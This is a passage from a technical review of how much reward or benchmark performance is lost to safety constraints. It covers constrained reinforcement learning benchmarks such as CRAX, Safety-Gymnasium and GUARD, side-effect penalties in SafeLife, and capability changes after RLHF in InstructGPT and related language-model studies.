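PPO stayed under the limit on only two level 1 tasks, Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, with violation costs of 15.0 and 20.2. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the limit isn't binding on these tasks and that the methods differ there only in reward. On Walker Pathway, P3O earned 11% more reward than PPO. This can't be a benefit of the constraint, because an unconstrained agent could follow the same policy.

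At level 2 of Walker Pathway, PPO stayed under the limit, at 21.8, and earned 10,434. P3O, the best of the safe methods, earned 7,461, or 28% less. Since PPO's policy met the constraint, this loss came from the safe methods rather than the constraint itself. Other safe methods lost far more even at level 1, where CRPO earned 1,147 and FOCOPS 877, against PPO's 8,262.

The way safety methods apply the limit could explain why they reduce reward even when no robot exceeds it. Tomilin and colleagues divide the limit by the full length of an episode and update the penalties by comparing violations per step with the result. On Humanoid Height, where an episode can last 1,000 steps, the limit of 25 becomes 0.025 per step. A robot early in training that falls after 100 steps with a violation cost of 5 is far below the episode limit, but its rate is 0.05 per step, twice the permitted rate. The penalty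 would then rise and could make the robot too cautious early on. Nobody has tested whether this explains the lost reward.

Whether a limit binds also depends on how good the unconstrained agent is. In a separate comparison, soft actor-critic (SAC), trained without a constraint, broke the limit on Humanoid Height at level 1, where PPO had stayed within it. The constrained version of SAC earned 4,988 while remaining safe, against 2,719 for PPOLag. The best unconstrained policy might well exceed the limit of 25. If so, the limit does bind, and PPO hadn't found the behaviour that the limit forbids.

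On level 1 of Humanoid Velocity, PPO's violation cost was 1,153, or 46 times the cost limit. This is surprising because the designers set the speed limit equal to the speed that an unconstrained humanoid reaches, so it should have constrained PPO little or not at all. The agent that supplied the reference speed must have been slower than the PPO baseline in the main experiment.

### Safe methods that outscore the baseline

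The two large negative prices on Point Goal are evidence against reading the table as a simple measure of how much reward is lost to safety constraints. At level 2, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73.3 while staying under the limit, and PPO earned 30.0 with a violation cost of 97.3. At level 3, P3O earned 56.0 within the limit, more than twice PPO's 25.7.

PPOSauté earned 61.3 at level 2, twice as much as PPO, even though its violation cost of 126.9 made it less safe. Differences in safety therefore don't explain the gap in scores. FOCOPS, P3O and PPOSauté earned between 61 and 73, and every other method earned 30 or less. These three seem to have found a much better way of collecting goals that the others, including PPO, missed. The PPO baseline is therefore far below the best unconstrained score. If the highest score by any method is used as the baseline instead, the price becomes 0% at level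 2 and 12% at level 3. These figures may still be too low, because no run shows how much an agent could earn if it had learned the better strategy and was free to cut through hazards.

Even at level 1, retuning can turn a large loss of reward into a gain. In the earlier Point Push example, Tomilin and colleagues took the default update-size setting from software tuned for unconstrained walking and running. With that default, PPOLag earned 59% less reward than PPO. After retuning, it earned 26% more and was still under the safety limit.

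They did not retune PPO, so this isn't a fair comparison. The retuned runs were also shorter, at 300 million steps, and each average covers three runs instead of ten. Other shared settings mattered too. Encouraging more random exploration more than doubled the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on Point Push. Their violation costs stayed close to 25 under almost all settings, so checking only whether a method respected the limit would not have revealed that it was badly tuned.

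### Tightening the limit

Changing the cost limit is a cleaner experiment than changing the level, because the task stays the same. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35. PPOLag adapted to each limit in all the environments, and tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. Concavity predicts this pattern for the best safe policies. The result is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because PPOLag is often far from the best safe policy, and its training may just get worse as the penalties grow.

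The default limit of 25 comes from Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used set of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning and the model for several tasks in *CRAX*. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) used Safety-Gymnasium to test an agent that takes the limit as an input. They trained it on limits drawn at random between 0 and 30, then tested the same policy at limits of 0, 5, 15 and 25, so differences between its scores can't come from retraining. The agent tries to avoid exceeding the limit in each episode, which is stricter than meeting it on average, so its average violation cost is usually well below the limit.

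These results distinguish the effect of a hard task from the effect of a tight limit. The table gives the share of reward that the simplest robot, a point that moves on a plane, lost when the limit fell from 25 to 5. The percentages are again this report's calculations.

| Task | Loss at level 1 | Loss at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11% | 62% |
| Push | 9% | 37% |
| Button | 53% | 63% |
| Circle | 1% | 0% |

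On Goal and Push, the same tightening reduces reward by a much larger share at level 2. A car-like robot shows the same pattern on Goal, losing 10% of its reward at level 1 and 54% at level 2. This is better evidence for the effect of difficulty than the *CRAX* table because it doesn't depend on an unconstrained baseline. The effect isn't universal, though, since the limit hardly affects reward on Circle at either level and greatly affects it on Button even at level 1. Loosening the limit also adds less reward per unit as the limit rises, as the theory predicts. On Goal at level 2, reward rises from 1.0 to 3.9, 7.6 and 10.2 as the limit goes from 0 to 5, 15 and 25.

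On most of Safety-Gymnasium's running tasks, where the robot must keep to a speed limit, changing the number of permitted violations has little effect on reward. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the agent earned 3,027 with a limit of 0 and 3,054 with a limit of 25. An unconstrained agent in another study earned 8,654, almost three times as much. Obeying the speed limit greatly reduces reward, and allowing the agent to break it for a few steps in a long run recovers very little of the loss. A sweep over limits from 0 to 25 can therefore make a large loss of reward look negligible.

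### How far unconstrained agents exceed 25

That unconstrained score comes from *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, in which Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks for one million steps. In 12 of the 16 combinations the violation cost exceeded 25, ranging from 36 for MPO on a pushing task to 979 for MPO on HalfCheetah. Getting down to 25 therefore means cutting the violation cost by about a third in the first case and by 97% in the second.

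In the other four combinations, the unconstrained agent stayed under the limit because it had learned too little to exceed it, so these results don't show that the limit is lenient. On the four-legged Ant, PPO earned a reward of 45 with a violation cost of 1.4, while a safe method in the same study earned 2,779 with a violation cost of 0.4. On a racing-car task, MPO earned 1.1 and the same safe method earned 26.6, both within the limit.

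How far an unconstrained agent exceeds the safety limit also does not predict how much reward is lost by staying within it. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, MPO had a violation cost of 410, and the best method under the limit earned 17% less reward than MPO. On the pushing task, MPO was only 11 over the limit, and the best safe method earned 71% less. The 71% is rough because rewards on this task were small and varied widely between runs. Still, the contrast fits the theory that the lost reward depends on how much the safer alternatives earn, not on how often the unconstrained agent breaks the rule.

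An average also hides how violations are spread over episodes. Milosevic and colleagues therefore computed a "violation-depth profile" for each task, using policies trained to convergence with unconstrained SAC. For any amount b, the profile gives the expected time an agent spends after its accumulated violations have reached b, with later steps counting for less. On HalfCheetah, violations build up through ordinary running, whereas only 13% of episodes on the goal task and 11% on the pushing task contained any violation. Constraints like those on the goal and pushing tasks don't affect most episodes and may matter only when hazards happen to be in the agent's path. The violation totals behind the profiles give less weight to later steps, so they can't be compared directly with the limit of 25, which applies to whole episodes.

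### Aiming for no violations

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to any limit above zero when a violation stands for something like a collision with a person. They argue that even one such event is unacceptable, and that a limit of 25 turns a question about what safety requires into a setting that researchers can tune. In their account, when the target is set at zero, existing methods either remain unsafe or become safe but perform very poorly.

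Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the reward lost under safety constraints to the way the methods learn. CPO (constrained policy optimisation), an influential earlier method, responds to a violation by making whichever small change to the policy reduces violations most, regardless of reward. In their two-state example, the agent can enter a second state, where one action is safe and leads to the best reward, and another is unsafe. The best safe policy always enters and always takes the safe action. But while the agent still sometimes takes the unsafe action, entering less often also reduces violations, so CPO never learns to enter more often than it did at the start. If it began by entering half the time, it can earn at most half of the best safe reward, and a benchmark would count the shortfall as reward lost to safety.

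At each update, SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction of the largest reduction in violations that a small policy change could achieve, and tries to increase reward while meeting that requirement. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version approaches the lowest possible violation cost and, if the fraction is below one, the best reward available at that cost. The practical version relies on approximations and has weaker guarantees. It should improve both safety and reward when the changes that reduce violations don't also reduce reward.

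The experiments of Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that the training method matters a great deal when the cost limit is zero. On the car's Goal task at level 1, their agent earned a reward of 26.2 with a violation cost of 1.5, which was 21% less reward than with a limit of 25. A version trained only for the zero limit earned 9.6. The result also depended on a small tolerance in the rule that adjusts the penalty. Violation cost can't fall below a limit of zero, so without a tolerance the penalty can rise but never fall, and any early overshoot is permanent. A version without the tolerance earned 13.3 with a violation cost of 0.8. Adding a tolerance of 0.0001 raised its reward to 28.4 and its violation cost only to 1.8.

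Better methods helped much less on the harder level. On the point robot's Goal task at level 2, none of the five versions compared earned more than 1.0 with a limit of zero, while the main agent earned 10.2 with a limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues' account of existing methods fits this result but not the one on the easier level. It is unknown whether a better-trained agent could earn substantially more at level 2 without violations.

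## Whether robots with more dimensions pay more

In the two benchmarks that cover a wide range of bodies, robots with more motors don't reliably lose more performance to safety constraints. These comparisons are inconclusive because the task, the constraint or the quality of training usually changes along with the body. "Dimension" can also mean several things. A robot's action dimensions are the numbers it chooses at each step, usually one per motor, and its observation dimensions are the numbers it receives from its sensors. People also call a world large when it has many possible states, even if the agent has few controls.

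### From gridworlds to simulated robots

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small puzzles that each illustrate one safety problem. In one, based on the box-pushing game Sokoban, the agent has to get past a box without pushing it into a spot it can't be moved out of. These worlds have only dozens of states, which suited the methods of the time. An agent could store a separate value for every state, and one early penalty for side effects estimated how easily the agent could reach each state from every other. The computation for that penalty grows with the square of the number of states, so doing it directly is infeasible in a world with billions of them.

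Small worlds also made the results hard to trust. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warned of "safety by overfitting", in which a method works on a few hand-made layouts but not in general.

Also in 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei moved the problem into a physics simulator in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their 18 environments place objects at random in each episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. They also ran unconstrained algorithms to check that good performance didn't automatically produce safe behaviour. OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Safety Gym*, lists three ready-made robots called Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo.

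Slow physics simulation matters here because robots with many joints tend to need more training, and stopping too early can inflate the reported price. On one machine, Tomilin and colleagues measured between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second for the successor suite, Safety-Gymnasium, and between about 340,000 and a million for *CRAX*.

### Nine robots on the same task

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared nine robots on the same tasks. Besides the Point robot, they used a swimmer, a hopper, a four-legged ant, two walking robots, two robot arms and a drone. They trained each one with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an unconstrained algorithm, and with seven safe methods built on it. In the navigation task, a robot moves to a series of goals among eight danger zones, which are either static "hazards" or "ghosts" that drift towards the robot. The target violation cost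 was zero for all the safe methods, and none reliably achieved it.

Comparing the Point robot with the Ant seems to support the idea that larger bodies lose more reward under safety constraints. With static hazards, TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on violations during training, cut the Point robot's violation cost from 7.5 to 2.5 and its reward by only 3%. On the Ant, it cut the violation cost from 8.0 to 2.8, but reward fell 41%, from 59.4 to 35.0. When the hazards moved, the Ant's loss grew to 52%, while the Point robot lost no reward.

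Other methods failed on the Ant in different ways. CPO kept all of the reward with static hazards, but its violation cost was 8.1, no better than TRPO's, so its result doesn't show that the Ant can be made safer without losing reward. Safety Layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a linear model predicts to be safe. It halved the Point robot's violation cost, but on the Ant it raised violation cost to 46.0, nearly six times TRPO's, and lost 59% of the reward. Zhao and colleagues explain that a linear model predicts poorly when a robot's movements are complex.

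The pattern is less simple when the other seven robots are included. The table gives TRPO-Lagrangian's relative price on the navigation task, calculated from the published final scores, and the percentage by which its violation cost was lower than TRPO's.

| Robot | Action dimensions | Price, static hazards | Violation cost avoided | Price, moving ghosts | Violation cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
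| Point | 2 | 3% | 66% | −1% | 69% |
| Swimmer | 2 | 38% | 62% | 47% | 85% |
| Arm, 3 joints | 3 | 70% | 91% | 84% | 79% |
| Drone | 4 | 11% | 38% | −6% | 47% |
| Hopper | 5 | 26% | 12% | 55% | 45% |
| Arm, 6 joints | 6 | 72% | 54% | 46% | 83% |
| Humanoid | 6 | 48% | 7% | 55% | 33% |
| Ant | 8 | 41% | 65% | 52% | 71% |
| Walker | 10 | 40% | 66% | 47% | 75% |

With static hazards, the Point robot loses 3% of its reward and the Swimmer loses 38%, though both have two action dimensions. The Walker has five times as many dimensions as the Swimmer but loses about the same share. Zhao and colleagues also found no clear trend in reward or violation cost as robots gained more freedom of movement, for any family of safe methods they looked at.

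The results for the arms are too unstable to use. TRPO ignores violations, so its rewards should be similar whether the hazards move or not. On the seven other robots, its rewards under the two conditions differ by at most 11%. On the three-joint arm, however, it earned 19.9 with static hazards and 94.7 with moving ones, and on the six-joint arm it earned 4.4 with static hazards and 1.0 with moving ones. CPO earned 10.0 on the six-joint arm with moving hazards, ten times as much as TRPO, the unconstrained baseline. Each score is an average of only two training runs.

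Excluding the arms, the static-hazard results suggest that the price rises with dimension. The three robots with six or more action dimensions lost between 40% and 48%, and the four with fewer lost between 3% and 38%. The results with moving ghosts suggest that the price may depend on whether a robot has to coordinate joints rather than on how many it has. The five robots that move this way all lost between 47% and 55%, although they range from two action dimensions to ten, while the Point robot and the Drone, which propel themselves directly, lost nothing. This is only a hint, because it rests on one method and two runs per robot.

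Part of the loss on jointed robots also comes from training. With static hazards, TRPO-Lagrangian gave up 48% of the Humanoid's reward to avoid only 7% of its violation cost. CPO avoided 26% on the same robot and earned slightly more reward than TRPO, so most of that 48% was unnecessary. The Humanoid also had less practice than its relatives. Zhao and colleagues trained the Ant and the Walker for 30 million steps, because of their many dimensions, and the other robots for 6 million. (Their Humanoid has only six action dimensions because they fixed its arms in place.)

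### Harder constraints and safer behaviour

Zhao and colleagues report that most safe methods behaved more safely when moving ghosts replaced the static hazards, while keeping roughly the same reward. They based this on the Point robot and scored each method relative to TRPO. Averaged over all of training, the relative violation rate fell for six of the seven methods. But TRPO's own rate rose from 0.0067 to 0.0073 per step, so any method with an unchanged rate would look safer. The absolute rate fell for three methods, rose for three and stayed the same for TRPO-Lagrangian.

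The final policies give even weaker support. Relative to TRPO, only three of the seven had a lower violation cost with ghosts than with hazards. It also isn't clear that the ghosts were a harder constraint for this robot, since TRPO's final violation cost was 7.5 with hazards and 6.8 with ghosts.

The claim about reward holds for five of the seven methods, whose reward changed by less than 5%. Safety Layer lost 13%, and USL, which also corrects proposed actions, lost 10%.

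The Point robot is unrepresentative, though. TRPO-Lagrangian's price rose on six of the nine robots when the danger zones moved, and the Point robot was one of the three exceptions. Some of the increase reflects safer behaviour. The Swimmer's violation cost, for example, fell from 4.3 to 2.1. But the Ant's violation cost stayed almost the same, at 2.8 and 3.0, and its price still rose by 11 percentage points.

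### Prices by robot in CRAX

*CRAX* covers a wider range of robot bodies and trained all of them for the same 500 million steps. The table lists the level 1 prices from *CRAX* by number of action dimensions.

| Robot | Action dimensions | Observation dimensions | Price at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 11 | Reach 14% |
| Point | 2 | 62 | Push 0%, Goal 6%, Circle 10% |
| Walker | 6 | 17 | Pathway −11% |
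| Spider | 12 | 35 | Lift 1% |
| Humanoid | 17 | 376 | Height 7%, Velocity 55% |

The prices don't rise consistently with either count. The Spider has six times as many action dimensions as the Reacher, but its price is 1%, compared with the Reacher's 14%. The Humanoid has the highest price in the table, but only on Humanoid Velocity, one of its two tasks. Without that task, the two-jointed arm would have the highest price.

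The constraints explain more of the differences in price than the number of dimensions does. A speed limit conflicts with a reward for moving forward, so the Humanoid loses much of its reward when it obeys the limit. The Spider has to keep only two of its six feet off the ground, so it can still walk on four. At level 3 it can walk on only two, and its price rises to 99% with the same body and 12 motors. On Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, unconstrained PPO already met the limit at level 1, so those prices are little evidence of how the constraint affects a large robot.

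The comparison can't isolate the effect of dimension because each *CRAX* robot has its own tasks, apart from the three that the Point robot performs. Robot, task and type of constraint all change from one row to the next. A regression over these eight numbers wouldn't help, since hardly any pairs of tasks differ in only one respect.

### Learning from camera images

Tomilin and colleagues also changed what the robot observes while keeping its body, task and constraint the same. They trained PPO and three safe methods on the Point robot's tasks at level 1. In the standard setting, the robot receives 62 numbers describing its movement and surroundings. In the camera settings, it receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, from a camera either mounted on the robot or filming it from outside.

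Every method earned less reward from the mounted camera than from the 62 numbers, and even less from the outside camera. No method learned to push the block using the outside camera. The safe methods also had more trouble staying under the cost limit. On the other five *CRAX* tasks, no method, including PPO, learned anything useful from images.

These results show that safe policies are harder to learn from images, but they don't show that the price of safety is higher. Unconstrained PPO lost reward too, and the price depends on whether the safe methods lost more. If both earn almost nothing, the absolute price is close to zero. Switching to images also changes more than the number of dimensions. A camera mounted on the robot can't see what is behind it, so images may contain less information as well as making it harder to extract.

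### Side-effect penalties in a larger world

Studies of side effects test environment size rather than the number of motors. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task doesn't require, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase. Designers can't list every such change in advance, so researchers add a general penalty for disturbing things and check whether the agent can still complete its task.

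Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife* environment is a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which determine which cells live, die or appear at each step. An agent moves around the grid and earns reward for creating or removing patterns of cells. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, but a separate side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed them.

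Wainwright and Eckersley penalized an agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, which almost always reduced performance. In worlds without random growth, a penalty of 1 per cell lowered the completed share of a pattern-removal task from 76% to 70%, a relative loss of 8%. In worlds with cells that produced new life at random, the same penalty lowered completion from 76% to 29%, a relative loss of 62%. On a pattern-creation task, random growth raised the relative loss from 13% to 40%. In a navigation task, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the agent's disturbance of the green patterns.

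The penalty was poorly suited to this more complicated world, which weakens the evidence that complexity raises the price of safety. It counted the random growth as damage done by the agent, so the agent lost reward for changes it hadn't caused and had a reason to destroy new cells as they appeared.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a better-designed penalty in the same environment. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises actions that change the agent's ability to pursue some other, unrelated goal. The agent receives

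R(s, a) − λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where R is the task reward, Q(s, a) estimates how well the agent could do at the other goal after taking action a in state s, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a crate that the agent can easily move back changes Q very little, so it draws only a small penalty. Destroying a pattern for good may change Q a lot.

Earlier tests of AUP used gridworlds with dozens of states and averaged the penalty over many randomly generated goals. *SafeLife* has billions of states, so estimating Q for such goals would take far too much experience. Turner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compress what the agent sees into a single number and used that number as the only goal in the penalty.

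On an easy creation task, AUP earned more reward than ordinary PPO and caused 28% as many side effects. On a creation task with random growth, AUP earned 111% of PPO's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. With the simple penalty on changed cells, the agent usually earned no reward on this task, so the loss of reward depended on the choice of penalty. On a removal task, AUP matched PPO's reward but avoided only a quarter of the side effects. On a creation task with more green cells to avoid, AUP earned less than PPO and still caused 63% as many side effects.

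Like the negative prices in *CRAX*, the 111% means that PPO had not found the best policy. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that avoiding side effects may have to reduce the performance of a perfect agent, but not of one that is still learning. They suggest that the penalty may have helped training by steering the agent towards useful behaviour. A stronger penalty removed the benefit. At five times the default strength the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

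The clearest loss appeared when the green cells became denser while the type of world and the controls stayed the same. That fits the k/(2n) example, in which the loss depends on the number of constraints per dimension. The evidence is limited because the agents were mostly tested on the same eight layouts they had trained on. With more training layouts, side effects tended to increase, and the reward fell for AUP in its default, one-number form.

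### How to vary dimension alone

*HASARD* (2025), a safety benchmark built on the video game Doom, comes closest to a controlled experiment. It offers a simplified and a full set of actions, so the same agent can attempt the same task with fewer or more controls. PPOLag stayed within the cost limit with both sets, but on all six level 1 tasks its reward was lower with the full set, by 21% to 72%.

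An agent with the full set of actions could ignore the extra ones, so its best safe reward can't be lower than with the simplified set. The whole drop therefore comes from the difficulty of learning. The drop doesn't measure the price of safety, because the comparison has no unconstrained agent, which might have lost as much from the extra controls.

A direct test would train a safe agent and an unconstrained one on robots that differ only in their number of joints. For example, a swimmer of fixed length, mass and total motor strength could be divided into 3, 5 or 9 links, with the same goals, hazards and cost limit each time. A robot with more links could hold some joints rigid and move much as a simpler one does, so the best achievable reward should barely fall, with or without the constraint. A large drop in either agent's score would suggest that it needed more training. Researchers would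 need to train both agents until their scores stopped rising, tune them equally and do at least ten runs per setting, the number *CRAX* uses.

Two variations would help explain whatever price appeared. Adding controls that do nothing would make learning harder without changing the best reward either agent could achieve, so any change in the price would come from training. Adding constraints along with the joints, for example by counting contact between a hazard and any link instead of only the head, would show whether the price depends on the number of dimensions or the number of constraints.

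## What different tests show after training from human preferences

A language model can take any number of tests after one training run, whereas researchers usually have to retrain a robot for each new task. So if the measured effect of safety constraints on a language model's ability differs between tests, differences in training can't be the reason. A model trained on human preferences appears to have gained ability on some tests and lost half of it on others.

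### One model on eight tests

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, published unusually full before-and-after scores for InstructGPT. They used RLHF to train GPT-3 on contractors' demonstrations and rankings of answers, with PPO as the final stage. In a second version, which they called InstructGPT, they mixed text from GPT-3's original training data into the PPO stage.

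Two of their tests gave different results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible of four continuations. Accuracy was 0.781 before PPO, 0.743 after it, and 0.807 when the original data was mixed in. In DROP, the model reads a paragraph and answers a question that takes some reasoning. For example, one paragraph lists the shares of a city's population in five age groups, and the model has to name the second largest group. The DROP score was 27.5 before PPO, 13.1 after it, and 15.2 with the mix. With the mix, InstructGPT therefore scored 3% higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and 45% lower on DROP.

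Those scores are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no solved examples. Few-shot prompts include some, such as four more passages with answered questions for DROP. The table gives the relative price on eight tests, calculated from the published scores. A negative price is a gain over GPT-3.

| Test | The model's task | PPO, zero-shot | With mix, zero-shot | PPO, few-shot | With mix, few-shot |
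|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Choose yes or no: does a passage support a conclusion? | −25% | −19% | −16% | −25% |
| SST | Choose positive or negative for a snippet of text | −2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| HellaSwag | Choose one of four continuations | 5% | −3% | 4% | −4% |
| WSC | Write whom a pronoun refers to | 8% | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| QuAC | Write answers to linked questions about a paragraph | 19% | 2% | 21% | −4% |
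| SQuAD v2 | Write an answer, or that the paragraph doesn't contain one | 32% | 7% | 26% | 0% |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | 38% | 12% | 33% | 8% |
| DROP | Write an answer that takes reasoning about a paragraph | 52% | 45% | 21% | 5% |

An average over several tests depends just as much on which tests are included. After PPO, the mean zero-shot score rose by about 2% on the first four tests but fell by a third on the last four.

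Some of the figures are weak evidence. WSC has only 104 questions, and its zero-shot drop of 8% comes from six of them. RTE has 277 questions with two possible answers each, and GPT-3 got only 56% right, barely better than guessing. The gain on RTE may mean only that the raw model handled the question format badly. HellaSwag and DROP each have more than 9,000 questions, so chance can't explain the contrast between them.

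### Choosing an answer and writing one

The model chooses from a list of options on RTE, SST and HellaSwag, and writes its own answer on the other five tests. After PPO, performance dropped more on every test with written answers than on any multiple-choice test, with or without examples in the prompt.

Multiple-choice tests can hide a loss because researchers often score them only by whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose the probability of the right option falls from 60% to 40%, and three wrong options now have 20% each. The right option still ranks first, so the score doesn't change. But if the model answered by sampling from these probabilities, it would be right 40% of the time instead of 60%.

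Writing doesn't always produce a loss, however. On news summaries, the model's overlap with reference summaries rose from 0.196 to 0.227 after PPO. Contractors' prompts and rankings included summarisation, so the model had practised something close to this test. (The published scores for two different summary datasets are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Scores for written answers also depend on format. Ouyang and colleagues scored DROP by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44", the answer is correct but its F1 score is 0.6, because only three of its seven words appear in the reference. Contractors may well prefer the full sentence. If they do, training on their preferences lowers the score without making the model worse at reading.

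Few-shot results suggest that format, or a misunderstanding of the task, explains much of the DROP loss. After training on demonstrations but before PPO, the zero-shot score had already fallen from 27.5 to 15.8. With four examples in the prompt, the same model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it could evidently still do the task once it saw what kind of answer to give. After PPO, the model scored only 27.8 with examples. Mixing in the original training data brought the few-shot score back to 33.3.

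The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. After PPO training, the zero-shot DROP score is 52% lower than GPT-3's but only 17% lower than that of the model trained on demonstrations. The second comparison is approximate because Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from a slightly different model, which had trained on the demonstrations for fewer passes and with some original training text mixed in.

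Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the default penalty for drifting from GPT-3 by 100 on their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the model's reward and still didn't restore its scores on DROP and SQuAD, so the losses don't simply reflect how far PPO moved the model. Mixing in enough of GPT-3's original training text restored both scores with little loss of reward. Much of the drop in scores under PPO therefore came from the training method and was not an unavoidable result of following human preferences.

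### The case for a small or negative price

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued that large models lose little or no performance. They tested a mild intervention, a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They compared models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with and without the prompt. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. They think the prompt confuses small models, while large ones can use it.

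Askell and colleagues found that their safety prompt slightly lowered scores on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and that the loss didn't depend much on model size. But changing the format of the LAMBADA questions altered scores far more than the prompt did. A comparison that changed the format along with the safety method could therefore report a large loss or gain that had nothing to do with safety. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

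Bai and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, average accuracy rose on zero-shot tests and stayed level on few-shot tests. The same training improved the programming scores of models already specialised in code. Bai and colleagues suggest that large models lose less of their earlier learning when trained on something new, and they warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

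Their choice of tests may have favoured this result. Of the seven tests in their average, five are multiple choice (MMLU, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and the easy and hard versions of ARC), and LAMBADA requires a single word. TriviaQA is the only one in which the model has to recall a fact and write out the answer, and the only one on which the large models didn't improve. One exception is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern in the InstructGPT scores. The gains in programming are stronger evidence that the training reduces capability only slightly, because the model has to write a complete program that works.

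InstructGPT also gives reason to doubt that larger models always lose less on benchmarks. On zero-shot DROP, PPO reduced the score by 17% at 1.3 billion parameters, 38% at 6 billion and 52% at 175 billion. On SQuAD, the losses were 13%, 19% and 32%. These results show that larger models can lose more on some tests, but they don't refute Bai and colleagues, because the two teams used different training methods and data.

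A third favourable result comes from Sparrow, a dialogue agent built at DeepMind. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to give answers that people preferred and to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats or offering financial advice. They found no significant change in few-shot accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

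The baseline was the same model with a prompt that demonstrated good behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show any loss caused by the prompt itself. Reinforcement learning also left the first 64 of the model's 80 layers unchanged, which may have limited forgetting. With 14,041 questions, the test could detect a large loss but easily miss one of about a percentage point.

Tests also become less informative near their ceiling. GPT-3 scored 94.4% on few-shot SST both before and after PPO, while its translation score fell by a third. Judging whether a short text is positive or negative was so easy for the model that its other abilities could decline a lot without affecting the result. Human ratings can have a similar ceiling. Askell and colleagues found that contractors' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. They didn't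 believe the two models were equally capable, and attributed the result to the contractors' limited training and incentive to work quickly. Raters who miss the difference between those models could also miss a large loss of ability after safety training.

### Losses that grow with the strength of training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked scores throughout training rather than only before and after. Their baseline was OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, after they had trained it to follow instructions. In each round of preference training, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. The reward model was trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues.

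As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on multiple-choice common-sense questions rose and then fell. A developer who used only the common-sense tests would have reported a gain after stopping early, but a smaller gain or a loss after training for longer. On translation, the developer would have reported a loss either way. The result is consistent with the claim that large models lose little, since Bai and colleagues would also expect losses in a model with three billion parameters.

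Lin and colleagues then tried to recover the lost abilities. Of the simple methods they tried, averaging the model's weights from before and after preference training worked best. Replaying original training text, as the InstructGPT team had done, beat averaging only on reading comprehension. The largest replay set covered only about 0.03% of the original data, so it may have left out text that supported some abilities. A refined form of averaging, which mixes different layers in different proportions, improved Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, by 3.9% on reading comprehension and 1.9% on translation, but only 0.3% on common sense. Someone who tested only common sense would have seen little loss and little recovery. GPT-4, used as a judge, also preferred the averaged model's answers slightly more often.

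Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, varied the strength of preference training without retraining the model. They took models that had learned to follow instructions and trained one added layer on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. To choose each next word, the system combines the scores that the model gives to possible words with and without that layer:

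combined score = λ × (score with the layer) + (1 − λ) × (score without it)

Preference training has no effect at λ = 0, its normal effect at λ = 1, and an exaggerated effect at λ = 2. The table shows zero-shot scores for two models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B, MMLU | Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 59.8 | 57.0 |
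| 0.5 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| 1.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 60.0 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 54.7 |

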